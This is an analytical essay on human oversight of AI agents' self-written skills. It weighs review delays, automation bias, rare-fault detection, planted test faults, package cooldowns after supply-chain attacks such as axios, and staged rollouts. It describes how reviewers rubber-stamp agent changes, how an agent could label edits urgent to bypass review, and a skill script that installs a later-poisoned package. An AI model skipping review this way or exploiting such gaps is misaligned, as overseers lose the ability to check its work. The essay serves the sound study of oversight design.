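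Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer backlogs and spent less time on each change, but they inferred this from the comments because they had no record of reading time. A backlog would both lengthen the wait and shorten the reading, so their explanation doesn't imply that a long wait makes people careless. A compulsory delay, by contrast, doesn't add to anyone's workload. The study does show that a change can wait ten more hours without getting any more written criticism. The length of the wait also had no clear relation to whether the reviewer approved.

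Approvals may instead have risen because the agents improved. All the main agents received updates in 2025, and reviewers should approve better code more often. Yu and colleagues reply that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely and would not have commented less. This is not very convincing, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. They also found that the approval rate for people's changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That rules out reviewers becoming lenient about everything, but it is consistent with both improving agents and fading attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals as reviewers gained experience, but it also uses AIDev data, so it adds little independent support.

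Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who found that projects were reviewing more of their agents' changes. The two studies overlap by only a few months, and they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether any human had looked at a change, while Yu and colleagues asked how much regular reviewers wrote when they did look. If both are right, the chance that somebody examines a change has gone up, but the chance that this person sees the fault may have gone down.

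There is much less evidence about defects found after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than people's code, but a larger share of the modifications were corrections. Agents' code could therefore have had more corrections in total or fewer. Rejections aren't a good measure of faults either. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent, and according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejected ones closed without any comment on the code. Reviewers had abandoned some of them, and others were duplicates. None of these studies compares the time a person spent reading an agent's change with the defects found later, which would be the most useful comparison for setting a delay.

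### Warp's edits to skills

The software company Warp puts changes to its agents' skills through ordinary code review. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes this process for an agent that sorts incoming bug reports and requests, using a skill that explains what each label means. On one request, the agent left out the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing a specification. A member of Warp's team noticed and commented on the request to say which label was missing and why it belonged there.

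A second agent runs on a schedule and collects such comments. It compares what the sorting agent did with how people responded, and proposes the smallest edit to the skill that would address the feedback. Here the edit was to apply "ready to spec" whenever a request describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided what the solution should look like. The second agent opened a pull request with this edit and a description of the comments that led to it. After a person reviews and merges the pull request, the sorting agent uses the new text on its next run.

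Such a change is easy to review. The edit is short, in plain English, and has one purpose. The second agent collects feedback between runs, so reviewers don't get a new proposal after every comment. Most usefully, reviewers get a real case along with the rule, so they can check whether the new sentence would have given the right answer there. A reader of "match-payments" has no such case to check. If an accountant had written "never write off more than £5" under the £80,000 invoice, a pull request in Warp's style would contain both the new rule and the invoice that showed why it was necessary.

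But Warp's process starts when somebody notices a mistake. Everyone who opens the request can see a missing label. The process would improve a skill whose mistakes people can see, but might leave "match-payments" unchanged for months.

A short edit can also have wide effects. Warp advises people to write skills as principles rather than exhaustive rules, as they would when instructing a smart person. This keeps the files short and probably helps the agent with unfamiliar cases. But it makes review harder, because the reviewer has to judge how the agent will apply a phrase like "a real problem" to requests that nobody has written yet. The one real case in the description gives the reviewer little evidence about how the agent will handle others.

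Warp's setup requires approval but has no built-in delay. That is reasonable for labels, where a mistake does little harm and a contributor will soon complain. Warp's general advice is looser than its example, since it suggests keeping a human either at the final review or earlier, when feedback is filtered. If a team chose only the filtering, nobody would read the edits.

Both companies behind this account have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic published the article in a series about startups that use its models, and Warp runs the second agent on Oz, its own platform for managing agents. The article includes no figures for how many proposed edits reviewers refuse, how long they spend reading, or how often a merged edit turns out to be wrong. The number of refusals would be especially useful, because a reviewer who approved every edit unread would produce the same uninterrupted series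 of merged improvements that the article describes.

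## Experiments on time, rare faults and automation bias

Code review records can't isolate the effect of a wait on the reviewer, because a change that waited a long time usually did so for a reason, such as a busy reviewer or a difficult file. In an experiment, researchers can set the waiting time and plant the errors, so they know which ones people missed. Most of these experiments used paid volunteers or students and tasks lasting under a minute, which are very different from reviewing an agent's skills at a wholesaler's. But they are the most direct evidence on the second factor in the chain, the chance that a person who examines a fault sees it.

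### Following the machine and missing what it did not flag

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong output. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer would make an error of omission by skimming the third step of "match-payments" and overlooking the 1% rule because a security scan raised no warning. It would be an error of commission if the agent described the rule as safe in its own summary and the reviewer accepted this despite knowing about the £80,000 invoice.

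The review also covers complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, and it affected teams as well as individuals. So a notice telling reviewers to read carefully will probably achieve little, and a second reviewer may miss the same problems as the first.

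Since complacency depends on competing tasks, a delay could help by letting the reviewer choose when to read. Someone who has to approve a skill while preparing the payroll is likely to give it less attention than someone who can wait for a quiet hour. None of the experiments below tested this directly.

Automation bias persists with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group's accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice was free of errors. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good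 advice rather than from following bad advice. The model is also old by now, and a better one would make fewer mistakes, but people are worse at catching mistakes that seldom occur.

### Extra time after the machine's answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how long people had to think after seeing a machine's answer. They recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and a simple statistical model's prediction. They practised on 15 cases and were told that the model was 85% accurate. Then they judged 36 more cases in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and could not move on early.

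In eight of these cases, Rastogi and colleagues had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases they disagreed about a tenth of the time whatever the time limit, so the extra seconds didn't make them more likely to disagree in general. The estimated increase for reversed predictions is rough because each person saw only two of them at each time limit, and its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

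A pilot study had suggested that these limits ran from the time people needed to the time that was sufficient. The experiment therefore shows that rushing people does harm, but it did not test giving them more time than the task requires. For a skill that takes ten minutes to read properly, the equivalent would be comparing four minutes of reading with ten. A longer delay does not by itself mean that anyone spends the extra six minutes reading.

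The second experiment, with 479 people, had less encouraging results. The model now had only seven of the ten facts, so that people had information it lacked. One group never saw its predictions. Of the other four, two got 25 seconds for cases in which the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest, and one of these two was also told the model's confidence. The table shows how often each group was right when the model was wrong and its confidence was low.

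| Group | Seconds for these cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the prediction | 25 | 61.8% |
| Saw it, same time for every case | about 18 | 36.4% |
| Saw it, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% |
| Saw it, more time when the model was unsure | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, and knew that the model was unsure | 25 | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. It seems to have helped more when people also knew why they had it, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the time from the effect of the warning. Even the best-informed group did far worse than people who had the same 25 seconds but had never seen the wrong prediction. Across all cases, whether the prediction was right or wrong, every group scored between 61.0% and 61.9%.

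More time also had a drawback. People who got long time limits only for the doubtful cases, without an explanation, agreed less with the model's confident predictions than the other groups did. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long limits made the model seem worse than it was.

### A wait before the machine's answer

If a wrong answer is hard to forget, people may do better to think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, also from Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, and it identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

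In two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. Three other designs encouraged people to think first. In one, participants saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. In another, they had to give their own answer and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the other three. Correct choices rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions. Over all questions, the two kinds of design did about equally well, with 35% and 33% of answers fully correct, so the experiment gives no evidence that a wait improves the total result. A wait may still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does much more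 harm than rejecting a good one, as with a skill that can write off money.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the 30-second wait had an effect of its own. The wait took up six and a half minutes over a block of 13 questions. Participants rated the three designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and they resisted wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy mental effort, and a workplace can't count on all its reviewers being like that.

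Buçinca and colleagues took the idea for the wait from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), in which people also waited for the algorithm's answer. Park and colleagues argue that a word processor should respond quickly, but that a slower response may be better when an algorithm helps someone decide about parole. However, a slow answer can put people off. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020), people think better of a human prediction when they see effort behind it, because they think predicting is hard for humans. They think it is easy for an algorithm, so a slow response doesn't improve their opinion of the algorithm's prediction.

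A built-in delay gives the reviewer time after the agent has written its answer, but a team could still have the reviewer do some of the thinking before reading it. Before opening "match-payments", the reviewer could see only the task and write down how to treat a payment that falls short. An accountant might write "accept up to £5". The 1% rule would then contradict what the accountant had just written, which would make it much harder to miss. This step takes a minute or two and works equally well whether the delay is an hour or a week.

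### After a hundred sound skills

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers in that task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In real cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets turn up in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

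Experts are affected too. The trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. By analogy, a reviewer who often catches missing steps in skills may still be poor at catching a dangerous tolerance, perhaps never having seen one.

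If a reviewer has found nothing wrong with the last hundred skills, that is weaker evidence that the agent writes good skills than it seems. Even if 3% of skills were faulty, a perfect reviewer would see a hundred sound ones in a row about one time in 20 (0.97^100 is roughly 0.05). A reviewer who notices only 40% of faults would find nothing in a hundred skills just as often if 7.4% of skills were faulty. Because of the prevalence effect, a reviewer who rarely finds a fault also becomes less likely to notice the next one, which prolongs the clean record.

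Making people slow down does not solve the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing searchers to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy was bursts of trials with many targets, in which searchers learned whether they had been right. The forced slowdown is probably the closest laboratory test of a compulsory wait for reviewers who rarely find anything, but it lasted seconds and the task was visual, so the result applies only loosely to reading a skill.

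One reason may be that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Extra time will not help reviewers find more faults if they spend it thinking about something else.

A delay may help with a narrower kind of mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers sometimes get into the habit of pressing "absent" too quickly. In another experiment, searchers who could correct their previous response caught such mistakes themselves. A delay would help a reviewer who clicks "approve" out of habit and realises a moment later what the third step meant, as long as the reviewer can withdraw the approval before the skill activates.

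### Planting known faults

Airport screening uses the remedy that worked, making targets more common. Many countries require screening systems to occasionally project images of fictitious weapons into scans of real travellers' bags. When screeners spot one, they learn immediately that it was a test, and in the United States those who miss too many in a month must take extra training. A team could similarly add a faulty skill to its review queue now and then.

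Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this method on students who looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of the real trials. Mixing in extra trials with a known T made the students better at finding the real Ts, with hardly any false alarms. The earlier bursts of frequent targets had raised false alarms, which would matter for skills because every false alarm blocks a good skill.

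The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. So planting skills that contain a literal password would probably train reviewers to look for passwords without helping them catch the fault in "match-payments". To plant useful faults, a team has to know roughly what its next real fault will look like. It could start with altered versions of faults that it discovered too late.

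Becker and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 32 students. The students found 75.6% of real targets with planted targets and 68.0% without them. With planted targets, they looked earlier at the shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often, but did not inspect more of the display. Without planted targets, they never looked at the target in 17.8% of the trials that had one, and in about another 14% they looked straight at it and still missed it. A log showing that a reviewer scrolled past every line of a skill would therefore be weak evidence that the reviewer noticed what was wrong with it.

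Planted faults use up reading time. In the eye-tracking experiment, one trial in four was planted. At that rate, a reviewer who can read 12 skills properly each week would read nine real ones and three planted ones. If detection improved as much as it did for the students, the reviewer would find 17% fewer real faults than without planted skills, because the better detection would not make up for the three real skills left unread. If the reviewer read the planted skills in an extra half hour instead, the number of real faults found would rise by 11%, but using that half hour to read three more real skills would raise it by 25%. As a way of catching more faults, planting makes sense mainly for a reviewer who already reads everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases gave no better detection than having two people screen every image.

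The stronger argument for planted faults is that they let a team measure the reviewer's detection rate, since the team knows how many faults it planted but not how many real ones the reviewer missed. A team that plants three a week has 30 results after ten weeks. If the reviewer caught 12 of them, the true detection rate probably lies between 25% and 58%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess. The system must keep planted skills from ever activating, even if the reviewer approves them.

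### What an approval rate can show

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The company connects this with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many similar requests.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, though fatigue is plausible. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and the user should refuse 70 of the requests. An attentive user who refuses exactly those 70 and a careless user who refuses 70 at random both approve 93% of requests, but the careless user stops only about five of the bad ones. Researchers can tell the two apart by planting faults and measuring what share of them each user approves.

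Reading time can be stronger evidence. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims whose treatment did not match Cigna's list for the diagnosis, and a doctor signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that nobody went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

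Nobody can open and review a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were signing off without a proper review, even if many of the rejections were correct. A compulsory wait would not have changed that, because they could have signed off the same batches just as fast a week later. A system that holds skills should record whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long. A very short time rules out a proper review, but a long one doesn't confirm it, since the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it.

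### When review becomes an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also objects that such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool with known problems because a person has the last word, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

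A built-in delay could have this effect at the wholesaler's. Suppose that without a delay the firm would let its agent write ten skills that touch money, but it allows 15 because every skill now waits a week for review. If the same share of skills is faulty in both cases, the review has to stop a third of the faulty ones to keep the number that go live from rising. In the earlier example it stopped only 18%. At that rate, the firm would have more faulty skills in use than before, and a record showing that each had gone through the review period.

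The best reply to Green is that many organisations will use these systems whether or not anyone oversees them well. Agents already write skills and follow them within seconds, so a reviewer who stops 18% of the faulty ones does some good, provided the firm doesn't give the agent more freedom because of the review. Green's proposal partly answers this, since he would allow human oversight where an agency can show beforehand that it works. For skills, results from planted faults could provide that evidence. A reviewer who catches 40% of the planted faults may be good enough for skills that format reports, but the firm should not rely on that reviewer to let an agent write off customers' debts.

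## Waiting periods for new software packages

A waiting period for new software packages can work because other people and their scanners are examining the same public release in the meantime. The person who sets the waiting period usually examines nothing while it runs.

### How a bad release spreads

A package is code that a developer publishes for others to use, and a registry is the public server that distributes it. The largest JavaScript registry is npm. Packages rely on other packages, so a web application can contain hundreds that its developers have never opened. Developers often ask for a range of versions, such as 2.2.0 or any later small fix. A tool called a package manager then installs the newest version in that range, unless the project has fixed an exact one. Update tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check for new versions and open a pull request for each, and some projects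 merge these requests automatically. The monitoring company Datadog reports in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

This speed also helps an attacker who takes over a single developer's account. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. The added code ran in web browsers and replaced the addresses people were sending cryptocurrency to. It was available for about two hours before npm removed it. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages have more than 2 billion combined downloads a week, but that figure covers every version, so it doesn't show how many people received the altered code.

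A cooldown makes a project ignore any release younger than a set age. Suppose a project has a seven-day cooldown, and on Tuesday its package manager finds version 4.1, published that morning, and version 4.0, published last month. The package manager installs 4.0. If the registry removes 4.1 that afternoon, the project never receives it. Otherwise, 4.1 becomes available the following Tuesday without anyone in the project approving it.

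A cooldown is a built-in delay that ends in automatic activation. Automatic activation is less dangerous for packages than for an agent's skills, because the registry can withdraw a bad release for everyone, including projects that nobody was watching.

### From an option to a default

The programmer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in an influential blog post in November 2025. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Attackers could spend weeks or months preparing, but in eight of the ten attacks, someone detected the malicious code less than a week after it was published. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one of the attacks. He acknowledged that some attackers would still get through, but thought an 80–90% reduction in exposure was hard to beat for something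 free and easy.

Some tools had the feature before Woodruff's post. Renovate, another update tool, introduced a waiting option in 2019 for a different reason. Package authors could withdraw a package from npm within 72 hours, which could break any program that had already adopted it. Dependabot added an optional cooldown in July 2025. According to Nesbitt's survey of package managers, pnpm and Yarn followed in September and Bun in October. After Woodruff's post, uv added the feature in December, pip in January 2026 and npm in February.

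*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of them (9%) had turned on a cooldown, and the most common setting by far was seven days. In 43 cases, the project adopted the cooldown after a warning from a program that checks configuration files. The best known of these programs, zizmor, flags any cooldown shorter than seven days by default. Seven days may therefore be popular more because of zizmor's default than because anyone calculated that it was the right delay.

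GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced on 14 July that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing an ordinary update. Security updates still go out immediately, and projects can choose another period or none. GitHub says three days is longer than most attacks on popular packages last, but doesn't delay updates more than necessary. Some other tools already used the same period.

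Default cooldowns don't block every new release. Dependabot's cooldown affects only the pull requests it opens, so a developer who installs a package by hand can still get a version published ten minutes ago. pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but it will install a newer release if no release at least a day old fits the requested range.

### How many attacks each wait would have stopped

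GitHub's explanation relies partly on *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a blog post by the developer daniakash. The post reviews 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and estimates how long the malicious code in each was available. It gives a total only for a seven-day wait, but its estimates can be used to work out totals for shorter waits.

| Minimum age of a release | Attacks stopped, out of 21 | Borderline cases |
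|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 6 | 1 |
| 3 days | 8 | 2 |
| 7 days | 11 | 0 |

The table leaves out two incidents in which a wait would only have shortened the exposure. The borderline case at one day is an attack on a tool called Nx. The malicious packages were available for about a day according to the review, but for around four hours according to Datadog, so the one-day total should probably be seven. A one-day wait would also have stopped the attack on chalk and debug, which is not in the sample.

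By these figures, lengthening the wait from three days to seven would have stopped one to three more attacks over about eight years, but delayed every ordinary update by another four days. That may be worthwhile for a bank but not for a hobby project.

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of incidents. Daniakash chose ones that developers were likely to have heard of, including several that did not involve a package registry. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed a narrower group of 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. A strictly enforced one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. However, cooldowns are best suited to this kind of attack. Santos-Grueiro also had to infer some details because the registries no longer serve the malicious releases.

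The seven-day total may also be slightly too high. One of the 11 attacks was on tj-actions, a component for GitHub's automation system. Projects can refer to such a component by a label, which its owner can later move to different code. The blogger insanitybit (2025) points out in *on dependency cooldowns* that the label in that attack came to point to new code without users having to accept an update. A cooldown that applies only to new version numbers would not have delayed that code. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that attackers rewrote the labels of another widely used component in June 2026. A delay for skills has the same problem if it tracks a skill's name or version number instead of a hash of its contents.

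Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used detection times from GitHub's database of security advisories and download figures to estimate a suitable wait for npm. Tassio recommended eight days, close to the seven that many projects had already chosen.

### Who looks during the wait

While a project waits to install a new release, other people can find and remove malicious code, as they did in the attack on axios in March 2026. Axios is a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week. Just before midnight UTC on 30 March, the attacker published a malicious helper package called plain-crypto-js. An automatic scanner run by the security company Socket flagged it about six minutes later, at 00:05. According to a timeline on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026), the attacker used a maintainer's account at 00:21 to publish a version of axios that installed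 the helper. By about 01:00, others outside the project had also detected the attack, and users were filing reports, which the attacker deleted using the stolen account. At 01:38, another member of the axios project drew attention to the deleted reports and contacted the package registry, npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

The scanner had found the malicious code 15 minutes before the bad version of axios existed, yet that version stayed available for almost three hours. The scanner took six minutes to examine the code and detect the problem. Most of the delay came from waiting for someone with the power to stop the release. A one-day cooldown would have protected a project throughout, even if its developers were asleep.

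The number of early users also matters. As a hypothetical example, if each person who installs a bad release had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a problem, at least one of 10,000 early users would almost certainly notice. The chance would be 63% with 1,000 users and about 10% with 100. With a single user it would be 0.1%, even after a week's wait.

A waiting period helps only if someone examines the package during it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a study of malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019, found that they tended to stay available for long periods. The longest-lasting was a version of rpc-websocket, an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over. It stayed up for 1,216 days, so a seven-day cooldown would have made no practical difference. The recent attacks ended within hours because they hit popular packages and several companies now scan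 new releases continuously.

### If everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first, and he calls these early users "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited, no early users would be left to find the fault. In the invented case above, if 99% of the 10,000 users adopted a cooldown, the chance that one of the remaining 100 noticed the fault in time would fall to 10%.

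Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly and do not wait. He also thought that some users would always want the newest version. Socket's six-minute detection supports him. But the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, was found about five weeks after the malicious release, when somebody noticed that a system was running slower than expected. If fewer people had been running that release, the discovery might well have taken longer. Woodruff's reply is therefore strong for malware that a scanner can recognise, and weaker for faults that show up only in use, such as the 1% rule in "match-payments".

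Attackers may also adapt to waiting periods. Insanitybit argues that the encouraging figures come from a period when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. Datadog likewise expects patient attackers to keep their code inactive until the usual waiting period has passed. A scanner can still read inactive code, but it will flag the code only if one of its rules matches. Past incidents can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

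Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine it during that time, and nobody would receive it by accident. The Linux distribution Debian has a similar delay. Its packages usually spend two to ten days in the "unstable" branch before they move to "testing". A registry could also notify maintainers of a waiting release, so that a maintainer whose account had been stolen would learn about a release they never made. In the axios case, however, the attacker had changed the account's email address, according to UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, so the notice would have had to go to somebody else on the project as well.

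Woodruff agreed that such a queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who were used to it.

### Patient attacks and urgent fixes

Cooldowns do little against an attack that stays hidden for longer than the wait. In the review of 21 incidents, a malicious version of the package event-stream went undetected for about two months, and the attack on the software company SolarWinds went undetected for about nine months. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build system, which turns source code into the finished program, so customers received the malware in the company's own updates. A cooldown long enough to stop the event-stream attack would also leave a project about two months behind on ordinary bug fixes.

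Waiting can also add risk when the update is a security fix, because once the fix is public, attackers can study it to find the vulnerability and attack anyone who has not installed it. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the cooldown. But a tool can recognise an urgent fix only if someone has identified it as one, usually in an advisory that describes the vulnerability. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) compared the dates of 3,655 advisories with those of the fixes and found that 69% of the advisories came out after the fix, with a median delay of 25 days in those cases. If that is still typical, many fixes wait out the whole cooldown as routine updates because their advisories come out too late for the exemption to apply.

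The exemption can also let an attack through. Insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could announce a vulnerability in an older version so that users hurry to install the malicious new one. The attack is hypothetical, and a reader of Brockmeier's article replied that an attacker might not want to draw such attention to the release. Still, anyone who can declare an update urgent can shorten the time others have to examine it.

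Software has trouble telling security fixes from attacks. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional pnpm policy that blocks a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases of the same package. The policy blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. It blocked 14 of them because of a single security fix, version 6.3.1 of the package semver, which a maintainer had published by hand. None of the policy variations Santos-Grueiro tried could distinguish a recent fix of this kind from an attack.

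Cargo, the package manager for the programming language Rust, has an experimental cooldown for new releases. A developer who needs a release before the cooldown ends has to request that exact version, and Cargo records the choice. For skills, requiring the user to request the new version in this way would work better than an exemption that the agent can claim for itself. OpenClaw's agents already repair faulty skills mid-task. If an agent could skip the delay by calling a change an urgent fix, it could honestly do so every time a skill failed, and some of its most hurried edits would get no review.

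### Whether age is evidence

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting relies on someone else finding the problem in time. A 30-day-old package is not automatically safe, and a cooldown delays a trusted maintainer's urgent fix just as it delays an attacker's release. Sonatype would analyse each release and hold back only the suspicious ones. It sells a product that does this, Sonatype Firewall, so it gains if companies see cooldowns as inadequate. The article gives no figures for how many malicious releases the product catches or how many good ones it holds back. It accepts a short cooldown as an extra layer of protection.

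A week in public without a reported problem is evidence that a release is safe if enough people are examining it, though Sonatype is right that age alone proves nothing. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and others detect and remove 80% of the malicious ones within a week. About one in 50,000 of the remaining releases is then malicious. If nobody examines the releases, the figure stays at one in 10,000.

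No outsider runs or scans a private skill such as "match-payments", so delaying its use gives outsiders no chance to find problems. Package tools already treat private code differently. Bundler, which manages Ruby packages, lets developers set a cooldown for each source, so they can apply one to the public registry but not to their company's own server. Developers who exempt their company's server do so mainly because they trust their colleagues, but a cooldown there would also allow far fewer outside checks.

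The wholesaler would therefore have to gather the evidence, either by letting one employee's agent use the skill first or by testing it on old records. Suppose one past payment in 200 would expose the 1% rule because it fell short of a large invoice by a small percentage. A test on 300 randomly chosen payments has a 78% chance of including at least one such payment, and a test on 1,000 has a 99% chance. Someone must also compare the results with what the accountant did at the time, or the skill will mark the £80,000 invoice as paid and the test will appear to succeed. The test takes minutes, so the delay needs to last only until somebody has run it and read the results.

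Shared skills are closer to public packages. Paterson is building Soapstones, a public collection of instructions for agents, and plans two checks before anything appears in it. Moderators would look for attacks, and the owner of the agent that wrote the text would have to approve it, partly because agents may include passwords or other secrets by mistake. These checks would protect other users from hostile instructions, but a moderator who knows nothing about the wholesaler's customers would probably accept the 1% rule.

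Package cooldowns can also protect a private skill directly if its scripts download packages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a script asked for a package without specifying a version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it the next time it ran, even though the skill had not changed. No delay before the skill's activation would have helped, because there was nothing to find. Fixing the exact version of every package prevents this attack. A package cooldown gives weaker protection, since a package an attacker created for one skill may have no other users to notice what it does.

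## Staged rollouts: limited use before general use

In a staged rollout, a new version activates immediately for a small share of users or machines, and everyone else gets it only after that group has run it for a while without trouble. Engineers often call the first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A company updating its own service can't wait for outsiders to try the release first, as a project with a package cooldown does, so it chooses the first users itself and monitors what happens to them.

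### From one machine to every region

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has published unusually exact waiting times. In comments to the American standards agency NIST, AWS (2021) included a 2020 article in which its engineer Clare Liguori describes a typical deployment pipeline, the automated system that takes a change from code review to customers.

The code review is the last time a person has to look at the change. After automated tests, the pipeline installs the change on "one box", such as a single virtual machine, which usually handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. It monitors that box for at least an hour. Then it updates the other machines in the first region, usually no more than a third of them at a time, and waits at least 12 hours. AWS chooses a first region with little traffic, to limit the damage from a faulty change, and a second with heavy traffic, so that customers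 are likely to use every part of the new code. In the article's example, the change then goes to three regions, up to 12 more, and finally the rest, with waits of at least two to four hours between these steps. The whole process takes four or five working days.

The stopping rule is an alarm that goes off when, for example, too many requests fail or responses become slow. It automatically restores the old version and alerts an engineer, who often finds the restoration already under way. The single box needs its own alarm. If it handles 5% of requests and a fifth of those fail, the service's overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which may be too little to notice.

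Usually nobody watches a rollout, so AWS doesn't start one at night or at weekends, when engineers take longer to respond. Many teams avoid Fridays too. But under a seven-day delay, a skill that an agent writes late on a Saturday would activate late the next Saturday, when nobody is around to notice what it does.

The change moves to the next stage automatically if no alarm goes off during the wait. The pipeline can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so a change that nobody has used doesn't advance. Brooker (2022) likewise recommends measuring the wait in hours, requests or both, and adds that the time is wasted if nobody is looking for signs of trouble.

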